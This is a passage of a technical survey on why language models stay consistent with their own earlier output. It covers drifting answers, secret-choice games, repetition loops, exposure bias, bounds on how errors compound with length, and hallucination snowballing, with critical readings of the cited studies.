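Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly in one text, so that each answer followed all the earlier ones. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. They suggest that the past answers give the model evidence of its own uncertainty, because they repeat one letter when it is confident and vary when it is unsure.

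A model's successive answers can settle at a lower accuracy than its first answer. On commonsense questions, the model scored 78 per cent when asked once, but only 50 per cent when Kim and colleagues pooled its successive answers. Some of this loss may come from the prompt, which illustrated the format with a made-up list of varied letters. When they began the sequence with five answers that the model had produced independently, the score returned to 78 per cent. A single early answer can misrepresent the model's beliefs, and five independent answers represent them better.

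They also trained the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. This greatly reduced the drift and roughly preserved accuracy, but they caution that the method stabilises wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

### When the text creates the fact

Staying committed to an earlier claim can be a mistake when the text reports a fact, but not when it invents one. An invented record of coin flips should stay consistent with its early flips, but a real coin's bias was fixed before the model wrote anything, so the model's guesses about its flips are not evidence of that bias.

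A guessing game shows how easily people can confuse the two cases. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". A model's state depends only on the text so far, and the text was the same in every run, so no run could hold a different choice from any other. Yet when he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten options. The model therefore made its choice when it answered, not before it replied "DONE", as people might naturally assume.

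When Shkolnikov then stated in the prompt that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When he instead let a model draw one option at random and put that draw into the text, the model favoured the same option afterwards in about 99 per cent of cases.

In this game, sticking to the draw is correct because the rules let the player pick any option but not change it once the text names it. The mistake is treating the later answer as evidence of an earlier choice, which Shkolnikov calls deferred commitment. Luo and colleagues had asked models about a secret at different points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the text contained no choice and almost none when it did, which suggests that there was no earlier belief to drift.

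The answer "I chose 7 because it is lucky" mixes the two kinds of fact. Naming 7 settles what the choice is for the rest of the game. But "because it is lucky" is a claim about what happened earlier, when there was neither a choice nor a reason. Shkolnikov found that the models' explanations matched whichever option had entered the text, so the models could justify any draw after the fact.

Questions about the world carry the same risk, because sampling can put an answer in the text that the model gave a lower probability. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, the models read a log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The usual sampling settings often ruled out the false answer. Where they left it possible, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though some of these models gave the true answer a higher probability.

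Next-token training does little to help a model distinguish invented facts, researched facts and its own guesses. Novelists stay consistent with what they have written because they made it up, and historians do so because they looked it up. Neither reason applies when a model writes a guess in a historian's style, but the continuation that minimises log-loss is still one that is consistent with the guess.

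### Repetition loops

Loops are the easiest form of commitment to measure, because nobody has to judge whether a statement is true. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue a story about unicorns in the Andes by searching for the most probable text. The model ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. For almost every phrase they tried, including random ones, the phrase's probability rose each time it appeared.

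Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 3,000 sentences, including 1,000 made of random words, and repeated each one 100 times. After a single repetition, over 90 per cent of the words were more probable than on their first appearance. The probabilities kept rising with further repetition, then levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were likely to begin with, the kind of sentence the model tends to write when it always picks the most probable word.

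Human writers almost never repeat a sentence immediately. In the Wikipedia text, only 0.02 per cent of sentences repeated the one before. A model can still learn to repeat from such text, because its predictions depend on what usually follows once a repetition has begun. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is a loop, such as a faulty web page, that repeats its sentence 99 per cent of the time, and that ordinary documents repeat a sentence once in 10,000 times. The overall rate is then about 0.02 per cent, but the ideal probability of another repetition is 49 per cent after one and 99 per cent after two. These figures are invented, but they show that an ideal predictor could also fall into a loop, since only a loop is likely to have produced the text so far.

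*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that the training text affects looping. Models looped more when their training data contained more repetition, and far less when the researchers randomly blocked attention to repeated words during training.

The training text is probably only part of the cause. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave 17 models random pairs of tokens, always took the most probable next token, and kept only the last two tokens as input. The small model Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token for ever from 43 per cent of the starting pairs, compared with only 5 per cent for GPT-Neo-125M, a similar model trained on the same collection of text. Both families often produced a line break, but Pythia models kept repeating it while GPT-Neo models moved on to other tokens.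 The results show that models of similar size trained on the same data can behave differently. They show little about loops in long answers, because the method uses only two tokens of context and adding a short prefix can change the result.

### How a network copies

Part of the explanation lies in induction heads, which continue patterns. They are a type of attention head, the component of a transformer that collects information from earlier tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B as an example. An earlier head first records at each token which token came before it, so C is marked as having followed B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head uses these records to locate C and raises the probability that C comes next.

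This mechanism helps a model reuse a name or follow the examples in a prompt. It works the same way when the model itself wrote the first A B C. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that other units amplify the copying signal, and that loops can occur when induction heads outweigh the other heads.

However, copying doesn't explain how every loop starts. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token. The text became repetitive in 82 per cent of cases. For each loop, they made another prompt that already contained the repeated phrase twice, so that the model could produce the same loop by copying.

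The output was identical, but the process differed. The model was unsure at first in the copying prompts and grew confident over the first few cycles, while in the natural prompts it was confident almost from the start, and many heads contributed a little to the loop. Two heads were active in both cases, but in the natural prompts their activity peaked only after the second cycle, when the text contained two copies of the phrase. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins some other way and that its first repetitions then trigger copying. Repetition may start as a fallback when the model doesn't know how to continue.

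Much of this evidence comes from small research models, but loops remain a practical problem. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes how a loop sustains itself and becomes hard to leave once a model's probabilities concentrate on repeating.

The rule for choosing tokens also matters. A model that always takes the most probable token cannot leave a loop once repetition has become the most probable option. Holtzman and colleagues proposed drawing at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. This largely avoids loops while excluding the many very unlikely tokens that make sampling from the full distribution incoherent. But it avoids loops by occasionally picking a less probable token, and the model still assigns a high probability to repeating itself.

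### What further training changes

Training can weaken that preference. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificial texts that repeated one sentence many times, with a penalty if the probability of the sentence rose from one repetition to the next. In a stricter version, the probability had to fall each time. The model looped much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. Training on examples of a situation that human text almost never contains was enough to change how the model behaved in that situation.

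Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers to requests, doesn't target this problem. Vera Zúñiga reports from a companion study that a model became much better at following instructions but behaved the same in the two-token test. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on their coin test, and suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason. The models also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

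Instruction tuning should help with one part of the problem. It teaches the model to write as one consistent assistant, which leaves less doubt about what kind of writer it is. In the example of careful and careless writers, if only one writer in 1,000 is careless, an error in the first sentence raises the chance of another from 2.0 to just 2.2 per cent. A consistent character should therefore keep one error from making others much more likely. It wouldn't help with the date of the treaty, because a careful writer who has stated a date also stays with it.

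Reinforcement learning changes the incentive. The model receives a reward for its complete answer, rather than for predicting how a human author would have continued. If the reward depends on a correct final answer, withdrawing a wrong start can increase it, even though published text seldom includes such withdrawals. If the reward depends on whether readers like the answer, a confident and consistent answer may score better, whether or not it is right. The coin and loop experiments can't separate these effects. OpenAI tuned GPT-3.5, for example, with both example answers and reinforcement learning from human ratings.

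## Exposure bias and how errors grow with length

Loops and early commitments could occur even in a model that fitted its training text perfectly. Real models also make mistakes that no human writer would, and each mistake can make the next more likely, so errors could grow as the text gets longer.

### True text in training, its own text in use

Researchers described this problem when most text generators were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned that errors could accumulate quickly because teacher forcing never shows a network its own output. They proposed gradually replacing the true words with the network's own during training. Later that year, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*,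 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch between training and use "exposure bias".

People often use "exposure bias" to mean both the mismatch between training on real text and generating from the model's own text, and the accumulation of errors that this mismatch may cause. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two. A model could write slightly worse when continuing its own text than when continuing real text, without getting steadily worse as the text grows.

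Exposure bias also differs from self-delusion because it comes from the model's errors and shrinks with them, while self-delusion remains even when the model fits its records perfectly, as in the two-box game. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains why exposure bias shrinks. The log-losses at each position add up to the log-loss of the whole text, so training on real text minimises a measure of the distance between real texts and the texts the model would write. If that distance reached zero, the model's own text would follow the same distribution as real text, and there would be no exposure bias.

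Suppose a model's log-loss is 0.0001 bits per token above the lowest possible value. Over 500 tokens, the excess adds up to 0.05 bits. Pinsker's inequality then implies that any feature of a text, such as containing a contradiction, is at most 13 percentage points more or less common in the model's texts than in real ones. Cutting the excess to a quarter of its size halves this limit.

Self-delusion strengthens the model's early guess, while unfamiliar text makes predictions less reliable, which could push the model towards its guess, away from it, or into nonsense.

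### The quadratic bound

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show that training a language model on real text is a form of behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. The writer is the expert, the text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. Results about imitation learning in robots and self-driving cars therefore apply to language models too.

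The best-known bound on how errors grow with length comes from Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters, and T the number of steps. If each mistake affects only the step on which it happens, the learner makes about εT errors. In the worst case, a mistake takes the learner somewhere the expert never went, and it then errs at every remaining step. For example, a car trained only on data from drivers who stayed in the middle of the lane may drift towards the edge of the road. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 errors, and adding these up over all steps gives at most εT(T + 1)/2, which the usual bound rounds up to εT².

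With an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected number of errors is as follows.

| Steps | Each mistake costs one step | First mistake ruins the rest | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps doubles the errors in the first case and almost quadruples them in the second. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't determine where between the two a real model falls.

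The learner can do better if the expert also shows what to do in the situations the learner gets into, as in the DAgger method. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state the resulting bound in terms of recoverability, the most that the learner can lose from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner never loses more than three steps from a mistake, an error rate of one in 1,000 leads to a loss of at most about three steps in 1,000. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, like the fall from the cliff in Swamy and colleagues' example, the bound is quadratic again even with the expert's corrections.

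### The argument that long texts must fail

A simpler argument is that long texts will almost always contain an error. In a May 2023 post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described models that write token by token as "exponentially diverging and doomed". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens contain no error is (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01, this is about 0.7 per cent for 500 tokens.

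Arbuzov and colleagues object that errors are not independent and that some tokens matter far more than others. Independence turns out to be less important than it looks. By the product rule, the chance of no error is always

(1 − e1) × (1 − e2) × … × (1 − en)

where et is the chance of an error at position t when everything before it is right. What the argument needs is for these rates not to fall towards zero. If the rate were 1 per cent for the first 50 tokens and zero afterwards, the chance of a flawless text would be about 60 per cent at any length.

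Arbuzov and colleagues argue that something like this happens. They divide a text into a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, and a large majority that grammar and context make easy to predict. With k key tokens, the chance of a correct text is roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They cite a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If 45 of 500 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1 per cent and the rest are always right, the chance of a correct text rises from 0.7 to 64 per cent.

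However, if the share of key tokens stays at 9 per cent, the decay is still exponential, and the chance falls to 1 per cent at 5,000 tokens. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same benchmark. Also, a token that is easier to predict with distant context may not affect whether the answer is correct.

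They also point to majority voting, where taking the most common of several sampled answers raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. They argue that compounding errors would have made all the samples fail. But voting can work even when most samples are wrong. If 30 per cent of the samples give the right answer and the others are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

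On some tasks, the error rate rises with length instead of falling. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with one correct output. The share of correct sequences stayed near 100 per cent at short lengths, then fell faster than exponentially as length increased. The study concludes that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones.

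This doesn't show that earlier mistakes cause later ones. If a sequence counts as correct only when every step is right, it fails at its first mistake, and later mistakes can't lower the score further. The collapse therefore has to come from a rising chance of the first mistake. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a mechanism that could explain this rise in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*: small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. A two-parameter formula based on this idea closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations.

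### Whether an error is permanent

LeCun's formula gives the chance that a text contains no error, which is the chance of success only if the model can never recover from an error. Suppose instead that a text on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability 0.05 at each token. As the text grows, the chance that it is on track levels off at 0.05/(0.01 + 0.05) = 83 per cent. With a recovery probability of 0.001, it levels off at 9 per cent.

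Some recent theory still assumes that recovery is impossible. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a correct reference in a way that never lets later tokens undo an earlier error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot roll back an early error. A model normally can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Whether this counts as recovery depends on the task. A calculation with a corrected step can still end in the right answer, but a wrong word in a translation stays in the text.

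An error can also raise the chance of further errors without making them certain. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes the failure rate at step t as a basic rate q plus a fixed amount c for every earlier error, on average. The failure rate is then approximately

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

With a basic rate of 1 per cent and c = 0.05, the failure rate reaches 11 per cent at step 50. The paper offers the formula only as an intuition and does not fit either number to data. The formula also assumes that the effect of an error never fades, which needs experimental evidence.

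### Experiments on accumulation

In machine translation into English, the right half of a sentence is usually worse than the left, which looks like accumulating error. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second set of models to write sentences from the last word to the first. Accumulating errors should have made these models worse on the left half, which they wrote last, but they still did better on it. In translation from German to English, the left half scored 9.41 and the right half 7.83 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. With Japanese as the target language, the right half was better whichever end the models started from. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to sentence structure, because English sentences tend to begin with their most predictable part and Japanese sentences to end with it.

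Wu and colleagues then gave the models the true preceding words during translation instead of the models' own. Both halves improved, and the half written later improved more. From English to Chinese, the later half gained 2.64 BLEU points and the earlier one 1.70. They conclude that error propagation exists but that the literature overstates it. Even this smaller effect may be partly an artefact, because a sentence has many good translations and the true opening words reveal which one BLEU uses as the reference.

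He and colleagues avoided single reference answers by studying open-ended text. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by a longer passage from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote 20 more words. If reading its own text made the model write worse, the continuations of real passages should have been clearly better, and the gap should have widened as the passages grew longer.

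The gap was about 1 per cent or less on several automatic measures, and it didn't widen between passages of 20 and 60 words. Passages of 80 or 100 words gave similar results. Human raters scored continuations from 0 to 5, and their scores differed by about 1 per cent for quality and 3 per cent for how well the continuation fitted the passage, again with no clear trend with length.

Replacing 30 per cent of the words in a real passage with random ones lowered the score by about 10 per cent. But when the model continued a passage whose words had been shuffled, the damage shrank as it wrote more. He and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from accumulating.

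The model recovered its fluency, but not necessarily its factual accuracy. The automatic measures compare word patterns and vocabulary with those of real text. In one printed sample, which continues the model's own passage about the Australian air force officer Frank Headlam, Headlam flies Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. The sentence is fluent, and He and colleagues noticed no difference in quality between such samples and those that continued real text. They also point out that a model that ignored all earlier words would easily pass their test.

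Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questioned whether exposure bias is a separate problem. Training on true text follows directly from the product rule and the log-loss, and a sufficiently powerful model trained this way can match its training text exactly. He argued that the real difficulty is generalising to sentences that didn't occur in training. On this view, the proposed remedies help because they stop the model from fitting its training sentences too closely.

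Schmidt tested this with small recurrent networks on a million sentences from books. A standard language model had a loss of 47.65 per sentence on its training text and 53.01 on new text. His method, which trains partly on words near the model's own predictions, had a higher loss on the training text (48.52) but a lower one on new text (52.54), as expected from a remedy that reduces overfitting. However, part of the gain came from a different model design, which reached 52.66 on new text with ordinary training. The comparison also uses only sentences that people wrote, so it doesn't test how the models behave after their own mistakes.

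Arora and colleagues measured accumulation more directly. They had GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens, up to a total length of 512. At each position, they compared its probabilities with those of an oracle, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia that they treated as correct. They then compared GPT-2's total error on its own text with the total it would have made at its average error rate on real text. Without accumulation, the two totals would be equal.

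The error along GPT-2's own text grew faster than linearly with length. It was 39 per cent above the no-accumulation level with ordinary random sampling and 61 per cent above it when the model always chose the most probable token. Arora and colleagues call the growth near-quadratic, which fits the shape of the curve but not the size of the effect. At this length, the bound allows a total error of up to 512 times the no-accumulation level, but they measured 1.2 to 1.7 times.

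They also found that perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's predictions, doesn't detect this accumulation. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on real text, but only 0.40 with the error on the model's own text. A model's test score on human text is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how far its own writing will drift.

The link between error accumulation and poor writing is less certain. Taking the most probable token every time produced the most repetitive text and a large excess of errors. Because the sampling method does not change the model, Arora and colleagues attribute the difference in quality to accumulation. But always taking the most probable token leads to loops anyway, and a loop can be a faithful continuation of repeated text. In addition, the oracle was a variant of GPT-2, and its probabilities may be poor on such strange text.

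He and colleagues ran a similar test and got a very different result. They treated a large trained model's predictions as correct, trained a smaller model on its output, and compared the two models' predictions for the next word. The smaller model's error was only 1 to 3 per cent higher after its own text than after the larger model's. The texts were shorter than in Arora and colleagues' test, and the error measure had an upper limit, so a few disastrous predictions counted for less. He and colleagues' smaller model was also trained on text from the model it was tested against, while GPT-2 was trained mainly on web pages and tested against a model of Wikipedia. Some of GPT-2's excess error may reflect a gradual drift from an encyclopedia's style to that of the web. Theoretical work since 2024 suggests that such differences depend largely on how well a model fits its target.

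### When length does no harm

Foster and colleagues found that much of the quadratic bound came from how earlier work measured error. The older analysis uses the average rate at which the learner's choice differs from the expert's, and assumes that any such step might ruin the rest. Log-loss contains more information. Its sum over the steps is the log-loss of the entire sequence, so the learner estimates the probabilities of complete sequences.

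Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of candidate models and that one of them is the expert, an assumption called realisability. After training on n texts, the squared distance between the learned model's texts and the expert's is at most

2 × log(|Π| / δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidates and log is the natural logarithm. The distance is the Hellinger distance, which limits how much the two models can differ on any score. With a million candidates, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.01, it is at most 0.06. If we score every text between 0 and 1, the learned model's average is therefore at most 0.06 below the expert's. A real network has far more possible settings than this, but the length of the texts appears nowhere in the formula.

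Longer texts give a model more places to go wrong, but they also give training more places to detect a wrong candidate model. A candidate that errs slightly at every token has a clearly worse total loss on long texts, so training can rule it out with fewer texts. This argument depends on the model using the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does. If it had separate parameters for each position, it would have more to learn from a longer text.

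For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the total score lost to mistakes over T steps then grows with T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also show that an expert's corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions about the candidates. Human writers are less predictable, and when the expert chooses at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in some problems where the score can grow with every step, unless mistakes are recoverable.

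Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game matched the theory. The learner's shortfall, measured as a share of the total score, stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task grew longer. In simplified tests with language models, performance was also largely independent of length, though Foster and colleagues describe these results as more nuanced.

The guarantee covers scores that depend only on the prompt and the text, such as coherence. It doesn't rule out self-delusion, because whether a statement about a real café's menu is true also depends on the menu itself.

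### When no candidate is right

Real networks probably cannot represent the exact distribution of human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case, called misspecification, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They construct problems in which the best candidate model's squared distance from the true distribution is at most ε² for texts of any length. Yet training with the log-loss selects a model whose squared distance grows like ε²H, where H is the length in tokens, until it levels off. If ε² is 0.001, the error is small for ten tokens and potentially very large for 1,000.

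An invented example shows how this can happen. Two models predict strings of fair coin flips. Model A is exactly right for 999 prompts in 1,000, but for the remaining prompt its predictions are bad enough to add one bit per token to its log-loss. Model B gives heads a probability of 51.8 per cent for every prompt, which adds about 0.0009 bits per token. Model A's average increase is 0.001 bits per token, so B has the lower log-loss.

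For strings of 100 flips, B is a good choice, because it averages 51.8 heads instead of 50, and chance alone usually moves the count by about 5. For strings of 10,000 flips, B averages about 5,180 heads instead of 5,000, while chance usually moves the count by about 50, so almost all its strings are visibly wrong. Model A would still be perfect for 999 prompts in 1,000. Log-loss adds up penalties token by token, so it gives a better score to a small error everywhere than to a large error in one place, even though the small error spoils almost every long text.

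Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage by an approximation factor, which is the ratio of the learned model's squared distance from the truth to the best candidate's, ignoring an error that disappears with more data. A factor of H, the sequence length, means that the error grows in proportion to length, whereas a constant factor would mean that length does no harm. In the worst case, ordinary log-loss can fail completely, because a candidate that assigns zero probability to a single real token has an infinite loss.

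The training texts provably contain enough information to avoid error growth with length. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant factor by comparing candidates on whole sequences. But it requires solving a nested optimisation problem, in which one search has to find the best answer to another, and that is impractical for large models.

Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the factor to about H by smoothing the probabilities in the log-loss and adding a new way of checking candidates on held-out data. The smoothing requires the expert's own probabilities for each token, which are available when a small model learns from a larger one but not when a model learns from human text. They also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do better than a factor proportional to H, even if an expert corrects the learner's own attempts.

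The remaining possibility is a different kind of training that is still fast enough to use. The analysis covers a simplified type of model, in which the features of the text are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of H. With only two possible tokens, extra computation does reduce the factor. For any fixed number K, a method can achieve a factor of H/K in time polynomial in the length, but that time rises steeply as K grows. These results leave open whether an efficient method could achieve a factor in between, such as the square root of H.

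These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a particular language model gets worse with length. Foster and colleagues had already found that the log-loss avoids the problem, even without a perfect candidate, if some candidate is close to the truth by a stricter measure. This measure heavily penalises giving real texts far too little probability. Model A in the coin example fails this condition because of its one bad prompt.

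Under misspecification, a better model can also partly offset the effect of greater length. If the error grows like ε²H, a model with a tenth of the squared error can write texts ten times as long before drifting equally far. This could be why newer models stay coherent for many pages while their smaller predecessors wandered after a few paragraphs, although nobody has measured ε² for a real language model.

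## False statements that lead to more false statements

The model that He and colleagues tested returned to fluent prose after a damaged passage, but fluent prose can still build on a false statement. If a model answers a question wrongly and then explains its answer, the explanation has to support the mistake and will probably contain more false statements. Researchers call this snowballing, after *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

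### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. A model that gave the wrong answer could therefore support it only by making up a factor, a senator or a flight.

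ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 answered the questions in spring 2023, with the most probable token always chosen. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 96 per cent of GPT-4's. ChatGPT was wrong 60 per cent of the time and GPT-4 83 per cent, both worse than chance. Because all questions in a set had the same right answer, these rates partly reflect a preference for "Yes" or "No". GPT-4 answered "No" for three quarters of the primes, but "Yes" to almost nine in ten questions about flights and senators.

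In one case, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. The researchers then opened a new session without the earlier text and asked only whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 correctly said no. They repeated this check for the false claims in every wrong answer. Averaged over the three sets of questions, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent.

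| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected later | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |

The paper reports 68.6 per cent for ChatGPT's claims about senators, but its count of 98 out of 153 gives 64 per cent. Correcting this lowers ChatGPT's average from 67 to 66 per cent.

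Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing under two conditions. The first is early commitment, where the model states its answer before working it out. Models learn this order from people's writing, which usually says yes or no before explaining. The second is that the question takes too many successive steps. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but finding a route requires knowing where one flight lands before choosing the next. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023, under standard assumptions, that a transformer can't solve such problems in a single step once they are large enough. The proof doesn't establish that a problem with 12 flights is large enough.

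### Reasoning before the answer

If early commitment causes the errors, a model that reasons before answering should make fewer of them. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60 to 9 per cent and GPT-4's from 83 to 4 per cent. Both models answered every senator question correctly.

Of the remaining errors, 55 of GPT-4's 58 and 123 of ChatGPT's 141 still contained claims that the model rejected when asked about them separately. In one, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the invented flight in its route. The paper stresses that about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining errors were of this kind, but their number had fallen from 1,086 to 55.

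The improvement didn't carry over to every model or question. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added an open model, Llama 2 70B Chat, in an expanded paper with the same title. The model rejected 94 per cent of its own false claims, but its error rate was still 67 per cent with step-by-step prompting. Random sampling and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable, didn't help either.

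The researchers also combined three questions into one, for example by asking which of three states had ever had a senator who attended Princeton. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, and over 65 per cent of the errors snowballed. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had again often committed to an answer too early.

Developers have since replaced these models, and many current ones write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace should remove the first condition for questions this simple, although an error in it could still lead to more errors.

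### What the separate question shows

GPT-4 proposed 13 as a factor of 9677, then rejected it when asked separately in a new session. The network was the same both times, so the difference must come from the text in its context. A lack of information therefore doesn't explain all the false claims.

However, every claim in the check was false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would have scored well without doing any arithmetic. This is a particular concern for the primes, because GPT-4 also tended to answer "No" to the original question. Including true claims would have shown how often GPT-4 rejected those too. The flight result is more convincing because the prompt listed every flight and GPT-4 had leaned towards "Yes" on the original questions.

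The check also doesn't show which mechanism produced the false claims. Faithful continuation would be enough to produce them, because a text that says a number isn't prime and then factorises it must name some factors. In wrong inference, the model would treat its own "No" as a sign that somebody had checked the number, and so become more confident that it isn't prime. The new session removes the "No", so it can't show whether this happened.

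Zhang and colleagues blame exposure bias. But an answer followed by an explanation is among the most common patterns in text, so the model's situation was hardly unfamiliar. It might have withdrawn its wrong answer if it had trained on many texts in which writers withdraw theirs. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on such examples.

### Larger models and longer answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in ordinary answers of a few hundred tokens. The study covers eleven open models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all answering without a reasoning trace. The prompts asked for biographies and descriptions of other subjects. Another language model, Claude, split each answer into single claims and checked them against web sources. A statistical model then estimated how likely a claim was to be false at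 the start and end of a typical answer.

The next table shows the results for the Qwen3 models on general topics. The first two columns of figures come from the study, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Parameters | False claims at the start | Relative rise | False claims at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
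| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The error rate at the start of an answer falls steadily as the models grow, while its relative rise over the answer mostly increases. Chakrabarti concludes from this that bigger models are less reliable. But the 32-billion-parameter model makes fewer false claims than any smaller one at both the start and the end of the answer, and the rise in percentage points shows no steady trend from 1.7 billion parameters upwards.

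A relative rise in the error rate tends to be larger when the starting rate is lower. A rate of 63 per cent, for example, can't double. Suppose that moving from the start to the end of an answer multiplies the odds of a false claim by 2.7 in every model. A rate of 63 per cent would then become 82 per cent, a relative rise of 30 per cent, and a rate of 11 per cent would become 25 per cent, a relative rise of nearly 130 per cent. The relative rise is more than four times as large in the better model, even though the odds change by the same factor in both.

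The problem is more extreme in the biographies. Chakrabarti's headline figure, a relative rise that grows up to 39-fold with model size, compares a model that starts at 90 per cent false claims with one that starts at 14 per cent. The trend also doesn't hold in the OLMo family, where the larger model's relative rise on biographies was smaller than the smaller model's and wasn't statistically significant.

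### Whether one false claim causes the next

Errors could also become more frequent later in an answer without snowballing, for instance if the model states what it is surest of first. Chakrabarti therefore compared claims that followed a false claim with claims that followed a true one. Harder topics make both the earlier and the later claim more likely to be false, so the main comparison uses only answers with at least one true and one false claim.

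| Parameters | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Without the restriction, the ratios run from 1.28 to 2.85, so topic difficulty explains much of the raw effect. The remaining ratio grows with model size, but the gap is 20 or 21 percentage points for the three larger models. As before, the ratio grows mainly because larger models make errors less often after true claims.

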